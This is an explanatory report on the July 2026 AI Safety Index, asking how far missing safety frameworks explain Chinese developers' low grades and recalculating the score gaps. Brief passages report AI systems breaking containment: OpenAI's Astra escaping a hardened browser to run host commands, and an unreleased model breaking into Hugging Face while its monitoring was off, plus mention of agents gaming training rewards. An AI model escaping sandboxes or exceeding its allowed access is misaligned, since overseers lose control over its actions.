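# Missing Frontier Safety Frameworks and the Low Safety Grades of Chinese AI Developers

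## What is a frontier safety framework, and which developers have published one?

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, what level of capability requires it to act, and what it will then do. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The frameworks address large-scale dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, or an AI system that people can no longer control. Developers began writing these policies voluntarily, but California and the European Union now have rules that partly overlap with them.

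Raters of AI companies pay close attention to whether a developer has such a policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes a prominent recurring report card called the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, an expert panel graded nine developers in six domains. The US developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest overall, with 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale that runs to 4.3. The three Chinese developers scored far lower, with 0.88 for Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), 0.87 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.47 for DeepSeek. None of the three had published a safety framework, and the reviewers' first recommendation to each was to publish one. The missing frameworks may explain much of the gap, but testing this requires a clear idea of what a framework contains.

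### One framework, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because the company has since had to apply its highest level to a real model. Version 2, from April 2025, covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI includes a danger only if it can identify a plausible path to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be measurable, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or irreversible.

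A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI, for example, has set two for cybersecurity, where skilled labour limits how many serious attacks hackers can mount and a capable model could remove that limit. A model reaches the High threshold if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack given only a general goal.

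OpenAI assesses a model's capabilities with automated tests that have warning scores set in advance. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best software tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the scores leave doubt, experts can probe the model by hand, and outside evaluators may join them.

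The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also examines the safeguards in place to lower the risk, such as refusal training, misuse filters or restricted release. At High, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases the model. At Critical, it also needs them during development, and it must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership then makes the decision, overseen by a board committee, and no outside body has a vote. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as it announces the change, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stays more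 protective than the rival.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI went through these steps with a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company determined on August 7 that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, and that it began monitoring all use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. On September 1, OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level.

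OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop unauthorised activity, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It released the model two days after the declaration, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

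The framework led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and to add monitoring that it estimated would use roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. But much was still left to the company's judgement. Once a model reaches the Critical threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until adequate safeguards have been specified. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, partly in response to a separate security incident, and kept its largest training run on hold until August 28, while smaller-scale work continued. When it formally declared that Astra had crossed the threshold, it also declared the safeguards sufficient. Whether OpenAI complied with the halt rule depends on when Astra is judged to have crossed the threshold, and OpenAI made that judgement itself.

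The thresholds add to this latitude by relying heavily on terms like "many" and "hardened". The self-improvement category is more specific. One sign of its Critical level is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Reviewers for Future of Life Institute complained that quantitative thresholds are rare across the industry, and they objected to the power of OpenAI's leadership to override the Safety Advisory Group. They grade this domain on four indicators: how a developer identifies risks, how it turns them into thresholds, how it treats them, and who inside the company is answerable. OpenAI's document gives reviewers something to assess for each indicator, but if a developer has no document, they have to piece together an answer from other material.

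Frameworks also go out of date. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with Californian and European requirements. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, but by August it had announced that it would revise that framework.

### The document and the practice

A framework is a document, separate from the testing, filtering and monitoring that a company's staff do. A company can have either without the other.

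Several Chinese developers have safeguards but no known framework. The Index's reviewers credited Z.ai with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and for managing threats from its own internal use of models. They noted that Alibaba Cloud divides safety work between the team behind its Qwen models and the company's security team. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up outside the Index, went further. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reported for Reuters that the company reduced the cyber-offensive capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it. Outsiders have no prior statement from Moonshot of how much hacking ability would be too much, so they cannot check the decision against one.

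Outside organizations can also test a developer's models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. In July 2025 CAICT released safety evaluations of 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. It rated nine of the 15 as medium risk. All three graded Chinese developers have therefore had models tested by an outside organization, but the tests don't show what any of them would do about a bad result, which is what a framework is meant to set out.

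It is easier to find the opposite case among US firms, where a published framework has weak practice behind it. xAI's framework sets thresholds, but the Index's reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, and judged the thresholds effectively non-binding. OpenAI had a much fuller policy in place in 2026 when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI therefore had a serious gap in day-to-day protection despite its detailed framework, though this does not prove that it broke a rule it had published.

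Outsiders cannot easily tell how far any company follows its own framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) sorts publishers by how fully they have implemented their frameworks. Its top category relies on what companies reported in a survey, and the Institute recorded the extent of implementation as unclear for two of the five publishers. The practices of firms with no framework are also hard to judge. In the 2026 Index, the Institute acknowledged that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice because companies control what they disclose.

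### Who has published one

By June 3, 2026, when the Institute closed its evidence for the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. The three graded Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had not, and neither had the French developer Mistral.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks identifying red lines for dangerous capabilities and the steps they would take if a model crossed them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. Z.ai has not published the framework it promised.

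The Chinese industry has moved quickly since June, and a framework published in the autumn would make this account out of date. The best running record in English is *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. Its headlines up to October 29, 2026 include several safety measures by Chinese developers but no announcement of a company framework.

| Developer | Graded in the Index? | Sign of a published framework by October 29, 2026 | Related news, August to October 2026 |
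|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | None | Staged release of its GLM-5.3 model |
| Alibaba Cloud | Yes | None | None in the headlines |
| DeepSeek | Yes | None | Work to stop AI agents from gaming their training rewards |
| Moonshot AI | No | None | Reduced hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| ByteDance | No | None | New safety department |
| Tencent | No | None | None in the headlines |
| MiniMax | No | None | None in the headlines |

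Headlines could miss a policy that a company quietly posted on its website in Chinese, so the entries for Tencent and MiniMax in particular are weak evidence of absence. A framework from DeepSeek or Alibaba, however, would be significant news for a newsletter devoted to Chinese AI safety. As of October 29, none of the seven developers is known to have published a framework. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which appears in the September headlines, comes from TC260, a state standards committee, rather than from a company setting its own thresholds.

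### Three meanings of "main driver"

The claim that missing safety frameworks are the main driver of Chinese developers' low safety grades can mean three different things, and evidence for one can count against another.

A developer without a safety framework does badly in Safety Frameworks, one of the Index's six equally weighted domains. The narrowest claim is that this direct effect accounts for most of the score gap between the Chinese developers and the US leaders. If so, giving the Chinese developers the leaders' Safety Frameworks grades and leaving their other grades unchanged would close most of the gap.

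A broader claim is that lacking a framework also lowers grades in the other five domains. This could plausibly happen in several ways. In Risk Assessment, the reviewers credited the leading developers with documented testing tied to their frameworks. Information Sharing has an indicator for adherence to the Seoul commitments, which are largely a promise to publish a framework. In Governance and Accountability, the reviewers gave credit for whistleblowing policies that cover violations of a safety framework, and a company without a framework cannot have such a policy. Low grades in these domains are not enough to show that the missing framework caused them, since a company might also score badly because it ran few tests or had no whistleblowing policy at all.

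On the remaining interpretation, the missing framework and the low grades in other domains share a cause, without one causing another. The company may do little work on severe risks, and so have little to put in a framework or show in the other domains. It may also do the work but keep it private. In that case it could raise its grades by publishing what it already does, whereas a framework from a company that does little safety work could leave the risk from its models unchanged.

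## How does the AI Safety Index grade developers, and what did the Chinese firms get?

Members of the Index's expert panel read the same evidence and give each developer letter grades in six domains. The Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six results to get the developer's overall score. Each domain therefore counts for one sixth of that score, regardless of how much evidence the reviewers had for it.

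### From evidence to a score

The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators. Each is one item of evidence, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. The Institute kept 35 from the previous edition and added two to Current Harms, one on how companies respond to serious incidents involving their products and one on military use.

| Domain | What reviewers grade | Indicators | Share of all indicators | Share of overall score |
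|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Tests carried out on current flagship models | 6 | 16% | 17% |
| Current Harms | Safety benchmark results, privacy, watermarking, incidents, military use | 9 | 24% | 17% |
| Safety Frameworks | The published framework | 4 | 11% | 17% |
| Existential Safety | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | 4 | 11% | 17% |
| Governance and Accountability | Company structure and whistleblowing | 4 | 11% | 17% |
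| Information Sharing | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, positions on regulation | 10 | 27% | 17% |

Safety Frameworks has only 4 of the 37 indicators but counts for a sixth of the score, so a developer with nothing to show there loses as much as it would in a larger domain. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, one Safety Frameworks indicator would count for about 4.2% of the overall score, compared with 1.7% for one in Information Sharing. Indicators in Existential Safety and in Governance and Accountability would count for as much as those in Safety Frameworks, so the extra weight isn't unique to frameworks.

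The Institute chose companies mainly by how their models ranked on April 11, 2026 on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing in advanced AI. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the cut-off.

Most of the evidence came from public documents, such as company policies, research papers and the reports developers publish with new models. The Institute also used benchmark results and investigative journalism, and on April 20 it emailed each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. The survey asked about things companies seldom publish, including their whistleblowing rules and the size of their safety teams, so Z.ai had a chance to earn credit that the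 other two Chinese firms missed. The Institute could not verify what companies told it and assumed that official reports were truthful.

The Institute's staff arranged this material in six grading sheets, one for each domain. Each sheet has tables showing what each company has done on each indicator. It also defines the indicators, explains why they matter and summarises relevant laws and standards, including Chinese ones. On June 3 the Institute gave the sheets to seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

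Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they chose, and they did not have to explain their grades. Each sheet described what an A, B, C, D or F should mean, so that reviewers would judge companies against a fixed standard instead of ranking them. The Institute publishes the averages and a selection of comments but keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed about a particular company.

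To average the letters, the Institute converts them to numbers: 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0 for an F. In the December 2025 edition, the Institute printed numerical scores for each domain. Z.ai scored 1.50 in Risk Assessment, 1.00 in Current Harms, 0.88 in Safety Frameworks, 0.33 in Existential Safety, 1.08 in Governance and Accountability, and 1.92 in Information Sharing. The average of these six scores is Z.ai's overall score of 1.12.

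The Institute then converts the averages back into letters, apparently by rounding down. A score of 1.12 becomes a D, which starts at 1.0, and anything below 0.7 becomes an F. A developer can therefore get an F even if some reviewers graded it higher. DeepSeek's F for Safety Frameworks in December 2025 came from an average of 0.55, so at least one reviewer must have given it a higher grade. The July 2026 edition has only letter grades for the domains, so these differences aren't visible.

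### The July 2026 scorecard

| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance and Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
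| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The text of the full report differs from its scorecard in two places. The text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but the scorecard gives it a C, since its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The Institute's two-page summary and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also give OpenAI a C. The text also says the highest grade in Existential Safety is a C-, but the highest on the scorecard is a D+. The table here follows the scorecard.

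Small differences in the overall score mean little. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, which is about how much the gap would change if one reviewer changed one company's grade in one domain by a single step, such as from D to D-. The top three companies' lead over the Chinese firms is far too large to explain this way.

The Chinese firms also got low grades in areas other than safety frameworks. All three failed Risk Assessment, where each of the leading US developers got a C+, and all three failed Existential Safety, though Meta, xAI and Mistral did too. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got their best grades in Current Harms, a C- each, which is one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta's D-. This domain depends heavily on how models perform in outside tests, and the reviewers found Alibaba Cloud's results stronger than they had expected.

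xAI shows that a published framework does not guarantee a better overall score. It has one, yet it finished below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Part of the reason is its F in Current Harms, where reviewers for the Institute criticised reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual abuse images of children.

### Inside the Safety Frameworks domain

The Institute took the four indicators in this domain from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management and also publishes its own ratings. SaferAI supplied much of the underlying evidence as well, but the Institute left the grading to its own panel. The indicators follow the order in which a company would manage a risk:

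- **Risk Identification** covers whether a company has addressed the dangers already known from research, and whether it looks for new ones by letting testers attack its models in open-ended ways.
- **Risk Analysis and Evaluation** covers how much risk the company is prepared to accept, and whether it has turned that into something measurable.
- **Risk Treatment** covers control over who can get at a model, measures against misuse and accidents, positive evidence that the model is safe, and monitoring throughout the model's life.
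- **Risk Governance** covers who is responsible for each risk, who checks them independently, whether staff can raise concerns, and what the company discloses.

The second indicator, the most demanding, calls for "if-then" pairs of measurements. One shows how dangerous a model has become, such as its success rate in a test of hacking skill. The other shows how well the safeguards work, such as the share of malicious requests they stop. If the first passes a set level, the second must reach a set level too. Writing down these pairs in advance would make it harder for a company to improvise when a profitable model turned out to be dangerous.

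The Institute's staff split the four indicators into 13 rows in the grading sheet. If a company had a framework, they summarised its content on each topic, usually with page numbers. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no framework, so the staff filled in their rows differently.

In seven of the rows, the Institute quoted from the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments (the CAICT commitments), a set of industry pledges that CAICT organised and all three firms have signed. The row on decision-making, for example, has a pledge to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety, and the row on risk tolerance has one to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". In most of these rows, the Institute added a note for reviewers that the companies had not published their own frameworks and that the pledges were only for reference.

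Five more rows have "Not applicable" for all three firms, covering the search for unknown risks, the conversion of risk tolerance into thresholds, internal advice and challenge, audits, and oversight by a board or similar body. The last row, on safety culture, has an entry only for Z.ai. It describes a Safety Center with ten or more full-time technical staff who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to break its rules).

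The domain covers published frameworks, so "not applicable" means only that a firm has published nothing on the topic. Firms with frameworks can have gaps here too. The Institute found no audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

In this domain, an F means "No credible framework", with risks, safeguards and governance all absent. A D means a weak framework that is vague about risks and safeguards and poorly defines who is accountable. Read literally, the scale seems to require an F for any firm without a framework, which includes all three Chinese firms and Mistral. DeepSeek and Mistral did get an F, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-.

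According to the Institute, reviewers gave firms without frameworks some credit for signing safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed these as generic. They also raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly because both have dedicated safety teams. The teams are more likely than the commitments to explain why these two firms did better than DeepSeek, since DeepSeek signed the same Chinese pledges and Mistral also got an F despite signing the Seoul commitments.

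The sheet contains evidence of a safety team at Z.ai. Such evidence is harder to trace for Alibaba Cloud, which has no entry in the safety culture row and did not answer the survey. The reviewers may have drawn on material from elsewhere in the Index, where they credited the company with dividing safety work between its model team and its security team. They may also have relied on their own knowledge.

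The difference between an F and a D- could be small, since an average of 0.69 would appear as an F and an average of 0.70 as a D-. The confidential grades behind a D- might also be mixed, with some reviewers applying the scale strictly and giving an F while others gave a D or better for the pledges and teams.

xAI's grade gives a rough idea of what a weak framework is worth. Its document has numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but the Institute could not find in it who decides whether to release a model, or any body that oversees the decision. xAI received a D, one step above the two Chinese firms that had published nothing. Meta's fuller framework earned a C- and Anthropic's a B-. A Chinese developer that published a short, vague document could therefore expect to gain little in this domain, and nearly all of the possible improvement would depend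 on what the document contained.

### The Chinese firms' grades since 2025

The Institute has graded Z.ai and DeepSeek in each of the last three editions and Alibaba Cloud in the last two.

| Edition | Z.ai overall | Z.ai frameworks | Alibaba Cloud overall | Alibaba Cloud frameworks | DeepSeek overall | DeepSeek frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | F (0.62) | F | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.37) | F |
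| December 2025 | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.98) | F (0.55) | D (1.02) | F (0.55) |
| July 2026 | D- (0.88) | D- | D- (0.87) | D- | F (0.47) | F |

None of the three firms had published a framework by the time of any of these editions, yet their overall scores changed considerably. DeepSeek's rose from 0.37 in July 2025 to 1.02 in December, then fell by 0.55. Its grade for Safety Frameworks was an F throughout. Its numerical score in that domain was 0.55 in December and cannot go below zero. Since the domain counts for one sixth of the overall score, it can have contributed at most 0.09 points to either change. More than four fifths of each change came from other domains. When its overall score fell, DeepSeek's grades dropped in Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing.

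Alibaba Cloud's frameworks grade rose from F to D- between December 2025 and July 2026, but its overall score fell from 0.98 to 0.87. Z.ai kept its D- for frameworks but lost 0.24 points overall, because lower grades in three other domains outweighed a better one in Current Harms.

These movements show that Chinese developers' scores can change substantially while the developers still lack a safety framework. That lack may nonetheless be important to the gap with the US leaders, because it can lower the Chinese developers' scores in every edition.

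Comparisons between editions also need some caution. The Institute used 33 indicators and six reviewers in July 2025, then 35 indicators and eight reviewers in December. By July 2026, two of those eight had left and one new reviewer had joined. The companies' flagship models also changed. A generally stricter panel is unlikely to explain the latest decline, because the scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fell by no more than 0.07, while those of the three Chinese firms fell by between 0.11 and 0.55. The new panel could still have been stricter with companies that disclose little.

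In July 2025 the Institute itself cautioned against a simple reading of the Chinese grades, because it was scoring companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture, and because China already regulated advanced AI. In the next edition, it added summaries of Chinese rules to the grading sheets to help reviewers take these differences into account.

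The July 2026 grades appear to be the most recent, as the Institute's website still presented that edition as the latest in late August. The Institute describes the Index as biannual and published its previous winter edition in December, so new grades could appear soon.

### The recommendation to publish a framework

The claim that missing frameworks drive the low grades draws on the recommendations in the July 2026 edition. The Institute gives Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek an identically worded first recommendation: "Publish a full safety framework and governance structure." Mistral, the only other graded company without a framework, gets the same first recommendation.

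The Institute's advice to the Chinese firms has become more uniform. In July 2025, it first advised Z.ai to publish the framework the company had promised in Seoul. It first advised DeepSeek to fix its model's extreme vulnerability to jailbreaks, and listed a framework last of three recommendations. By December 2025, a framework was its first recommendation for all three firms. It asked Z.ai to publish its full framework, and asked DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud for a "foundational" one together with a process for assessing risks, including basic tests of their models.

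Weak testing or weak governance may lower these firms' scores more than the missing framework does, even though the framework comes first on the list. The Institute introduces the recommendations on its website as ways for companies to improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort", so a framework could come first because it is comparatively easy to produce. The reviewers do not estimate in the recommendation how many points a framework would add.

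In explaining its recommendation, the Institute notes that each Chinese firm lacks a published framework and adds that "its rating largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". This seems to refer to the points the firms did receive, which reviewers attributed more to Chinese state requirements than to the companies' own initiative.

The other two recommendations, again identical for all three firms, address weaknesses outside the Safety Frameworks domain. One is to begin proactive safety research, which would count mainly towards Existential Safety, instead of simply deferring to regulators. The other is to establish and publish a whistleblower policy, which belongs under Governance and Accountability. The first recommendation also includes a governance structure, so a company that followed it in full could earn credit in two domains, and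 only part of that gain would be due to the framework.

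## How much of the gap closes if the frameworks grade is changed or removed?

Raising the three Chinese developers' Safety Frameworks grades to the level of the leading US developers would close about a fifth of the gap in overall scores, if nothing else changed. Removing the domain from the Index would leave the gap about the same. Missing frameworks therefore do not account for most of the gap through that domain's grade alone.

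No one appears to have published a rescoring or reweighting of the Index, so the calculations here are original, but anyone can repeat them with the scorecard and simple arithmetic. They cover only the direct effect of changing or removing the frameworks grade. They cannot show whether a missing framework also lowers grades in the other five domains.

### Dividing the gap among the six domains

Each company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, so the overall gap between two groups of companies is the average of their gaps in the six domains. A domain's share of the overall gap is its own gap divided by the sum of all six.

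The July scorecard in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives domain results only as letters, so the first step is to convert them back to points. On the Index's scale, a B+ is worth 3.3 points, a B 3.0 and a B- 2.7. A C+ is worth 2.3, a C 2.0 and a C- 1.7. A D+ is worth 1.3, a D 1.0 and a D- 0.7, and an F is worth 0.

In Safety Frameworks, Anthropic's B-, OpenAI's C+ and Google DeepMind's C become 2.7, 2.3 and 2.0, which average 2.33. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each have a D-, worth 0.7, and DeepSeek has an F, so the Chinese average is 0.47. The difference is 1.87 points. The same steps for the other domains give these results:

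| Domain | Leading US developers' average | Graded Chinese developers' average | Difference | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 2.30 | 0.00 | 2.30 | 22% |
| Governance and Accountability | 2.23 | 0.23 | 2.00 | 20% |
| Information Sharing | 2.90 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 20% |
| Safety Frameworks | 2.33 | 0.47 | 1.87 | 18% |
| Existential Safety | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 12% |
| Current Harms | 2.23 | 1.37 | 0.87 | 8% |
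| All six domains | 2.20 | 0.49 | 1.71 | 100% |

If the gap were spread evenly, each domain would account for about 17% of it. Safety Frameworks is very close to that, and three other domains account for more. Existential Safety accounts for little, mainly because the US leaders also do badly there. If the Chinese firms matched the leaders in Risk Assessment and in Governance and Accountability, they would close 42% of the gap, so on these figures they would have to match them in at least three domains to close half.

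### How much error the letters introduce

Calculating the gap from letter grades gives 1.71 points, which overstates it. The published overall scores average 2.32 for the US leaders and 0.74 for the Chinese firms, a gap of 1.58.

The likely reason is that the Institute appears to round scores down when converting them to letters. In December 2025, for example, Z.ai's score of 1.92 for Information Sharing appeared as a C- (1.7), although it was much closer to a C (2.0). The July scorecard fits this pattern, as all nine companies' published overall scores are between 0.06 and 0.31 points above the average of their six letter grades. If the Institute rounded to the nearest letter, some of the overall scores would probably be below that average.

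Rounding down to letter grades understates the Chinese firms' scores more because they have more Fs, and an F covers a wider range (0 to 0.69) than a D- (0.70 to 0.99). On average, the letters understate the leaders' overall scores by 0.12 points and the Chinese firms' by 0.25.

Given this uncertainty, the Safety Frameworks share of the published gap could be anywhere from 15% to 23%. It would be smallest if the leaders were all at the bottom of their letter bands and the Chinese firms were all at the top. The averages would then be 2.33 and 0.89, and the difference of 1.44, divided by six, would account for 0.24 points of the gap. The share would be largest in the opposite case, with averages of 2.66 and 0.47. The difference of 2.19 would then account for 0.37 points.

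The overall scores do not narrow this range. Each company's six domain scores must average to its published overall score, but the unpublished exact scores in its other domains could vary enough to allow either extreme. The range is similar for each Chinese firm taken separately, at roughly 15% to 24% of its distance from the leaders' average.

The other domains have error ranges too. Risk Assessment could account for 17% to 28% of the published gap, Information Sharing for 18% to 25%, and Governance and Accountability for 15% to 24%. Because these ranges overlap, the order of the top four domains is uncertain. Safety Frameworks could even be first, but it would still account for less than a quarter of the gap.

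The reviewers may have been lenient in giving Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- without a framework, and DeepSeek's F may also include some points. If all three had scored zero in this domain, the overall gap would have been between 1.65 and 1.73 points, and the domain would have accounted for 23% to 27% of it. Removing the credit that reviewers gave for pledges and safety teams therefore makes the missing frameworks look slightly more important, but the domain's share of the gap stays close to a quarter.

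Disagreement over the quality of the leaders' frameworks matters even less. SaferAI, which supplied the Index's indicators for this domain, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It gave Meta's 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, whereas the Index's reviewers ranked Google DeepMind's framework above Meta's. Lowering Google DeepMind's grade to Meta's C- would reduce the leaders' average overall score by at most 0.03 points.

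### Changing the grade

The simplest way to estimate how much a framework might raise a Chinese developer's overall score is to improve its Safety Frameworks grade and leave its other grades unchanged. The overall score changes by a sixth as much as the domain score. If Z.ai received Anthropic's B- instead of its D-, its domain score would rise by 2.0 points and its overall score by 0.33, from 0.88 to about 1.21. Because each letter grade covers a range of scores, the new overall score could be anywhere from 1.17 to 1.26.

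| Developer | New Safety Frameworks grade | Current overall score | New overall score | New overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | D, as xAI has | 0.88 | 0.88–0.98 | D- |
| Z.ai | C-, as Meta has | 0.88 | 1.00–1.10 | D- or D |
| Z.ai | B-, as Anthropic has | 0.88 | 1.17–1.26 | D |
| Z.ai | A+ | 0.88 | 1.43–1.48 | D+ |
| DeepSeek | D, as xAI has | 0.47 | 0.52–0.69 | F |

With the best framework grade any company received, Z.ai would still finish fifth, behind Meta (1.32). An A+ would move it past Meta but leave it more than half a point behind Google DeepMind (2.01). With xAI's framework grade, DeepSeek would still fail overall, though at the top of the range it would miss a D- by only about 0.01.

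Z.ai would gain more from Anthropic's B for Governance and Accountability than from Anthropic's framework grade, at any point within the rounding ranges. The B would raise Z.ai's score to between 1.27 and 1.43. Anthropic's grade for Information Sharing would raise it to between 1.22 and 1.33, and Anthropic's grade for Risk Assessment would raise it to between 1.15 and 1.33.

A framework matters more in a comparison with Meta. Z.ai is only 0.44 points behind Meta overall, partly because it scores much higher in Current Harms. A framework grade equal to Meta's would close 27% to 49% of that gap. Publishing a good framework could therefore be worthwhile for a company trying to move up a place or two, even though the US leaders would remain far ahead.

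Besides a framework, the reviewers advised the Chinese firms to publish a governance structure and a whistleblower policy. If all three firms followed this advice well enough to match the leaders' average in both Safety Frameworks and Governance and Accountability, between 31% and 47% of the gap would close. This estimate is generous, because the governance domain also covers a company's legal structure and how it has treated whistleblowers, which a new document would not change.

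### Removing the domain

A different test is to drop Safety Frameworks and average the other five domains, which shows how far apart the companies would be if nobody graded frameworks.

Removing the Safety Frameworks grade would narrow the overall gap from 1.58 points to about 1.52. The six domain gaps must add up to six times the overall gap, or 9.46 points. Subtracting the Safety Frameworks gap of 1.87 leaves 7.59, which is then averaged over the other five domains. Because of rounding, the new gap could be anywhere from 1.45 to 1.60, so it might grow slightly.

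Removing a domain shrinks the average gap only if the companies are further apart in that domain than in the others. In Safety Frameworks they are about as far apart as usual, so removing it barely changes the average gap, even though the domain accounts for about a fifth of it. Raising the Chinese firms' grades enough to close the gap in Safety Frameworks reduces the average gap by about a fifth, because the domain still counts toward the average.

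The rankings would hardly change either. Z.ai would score between 0.86 and 0.92 and Alibaba Cloud between 0.85 and 0.90, so those two might swap places. xAI would fall from 0.65 to between 0.52 and 0.58 because its D for frameworks is one of its best grades. That might put it behind DeepSeek, which would score between 0.43 and 0.56. No other positions could change.

### The same calculation for December 2025

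The missing frameworks accounted for more of the gap in the previous edition. The scorecard in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) has the US leaders averaging 2.35 overall and the three Chinese firms 1.04, a gap of 1.31. Converting the letters to points as before gives these shares:

| Domain | Difference, December 2025 | Share, December 2025 | Difference, July 2026 | Share, July 2026 |
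|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | 2.07 | 26% | 1.87 | 18% |
| Risk Assessment | 1.67 | 21% | 2.30 | 22% |
| Information Sharing | 1.33 | 17% | 2.00 | 20% |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.13 | 14% | 2.00 | 20% |
| Existential Safety | 1.00 | 12.5% | 1.20 | 12% |
| Current Harms | 0.80 | 10% | 0.87 | 8% |

Judged by letter grades, Safety Frameworks contributed the most to the gap in December. The Future of Life Institute's summary in *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) broadly supports this. It identifies risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing as the areas with the largest gaps between the top three companies and the other five, which included Meta and xAI as well as the Chinese firms. It attributes those gaps to limited disclosure, weak evidence of systematic safety processes and uneven use of robust evaluations.

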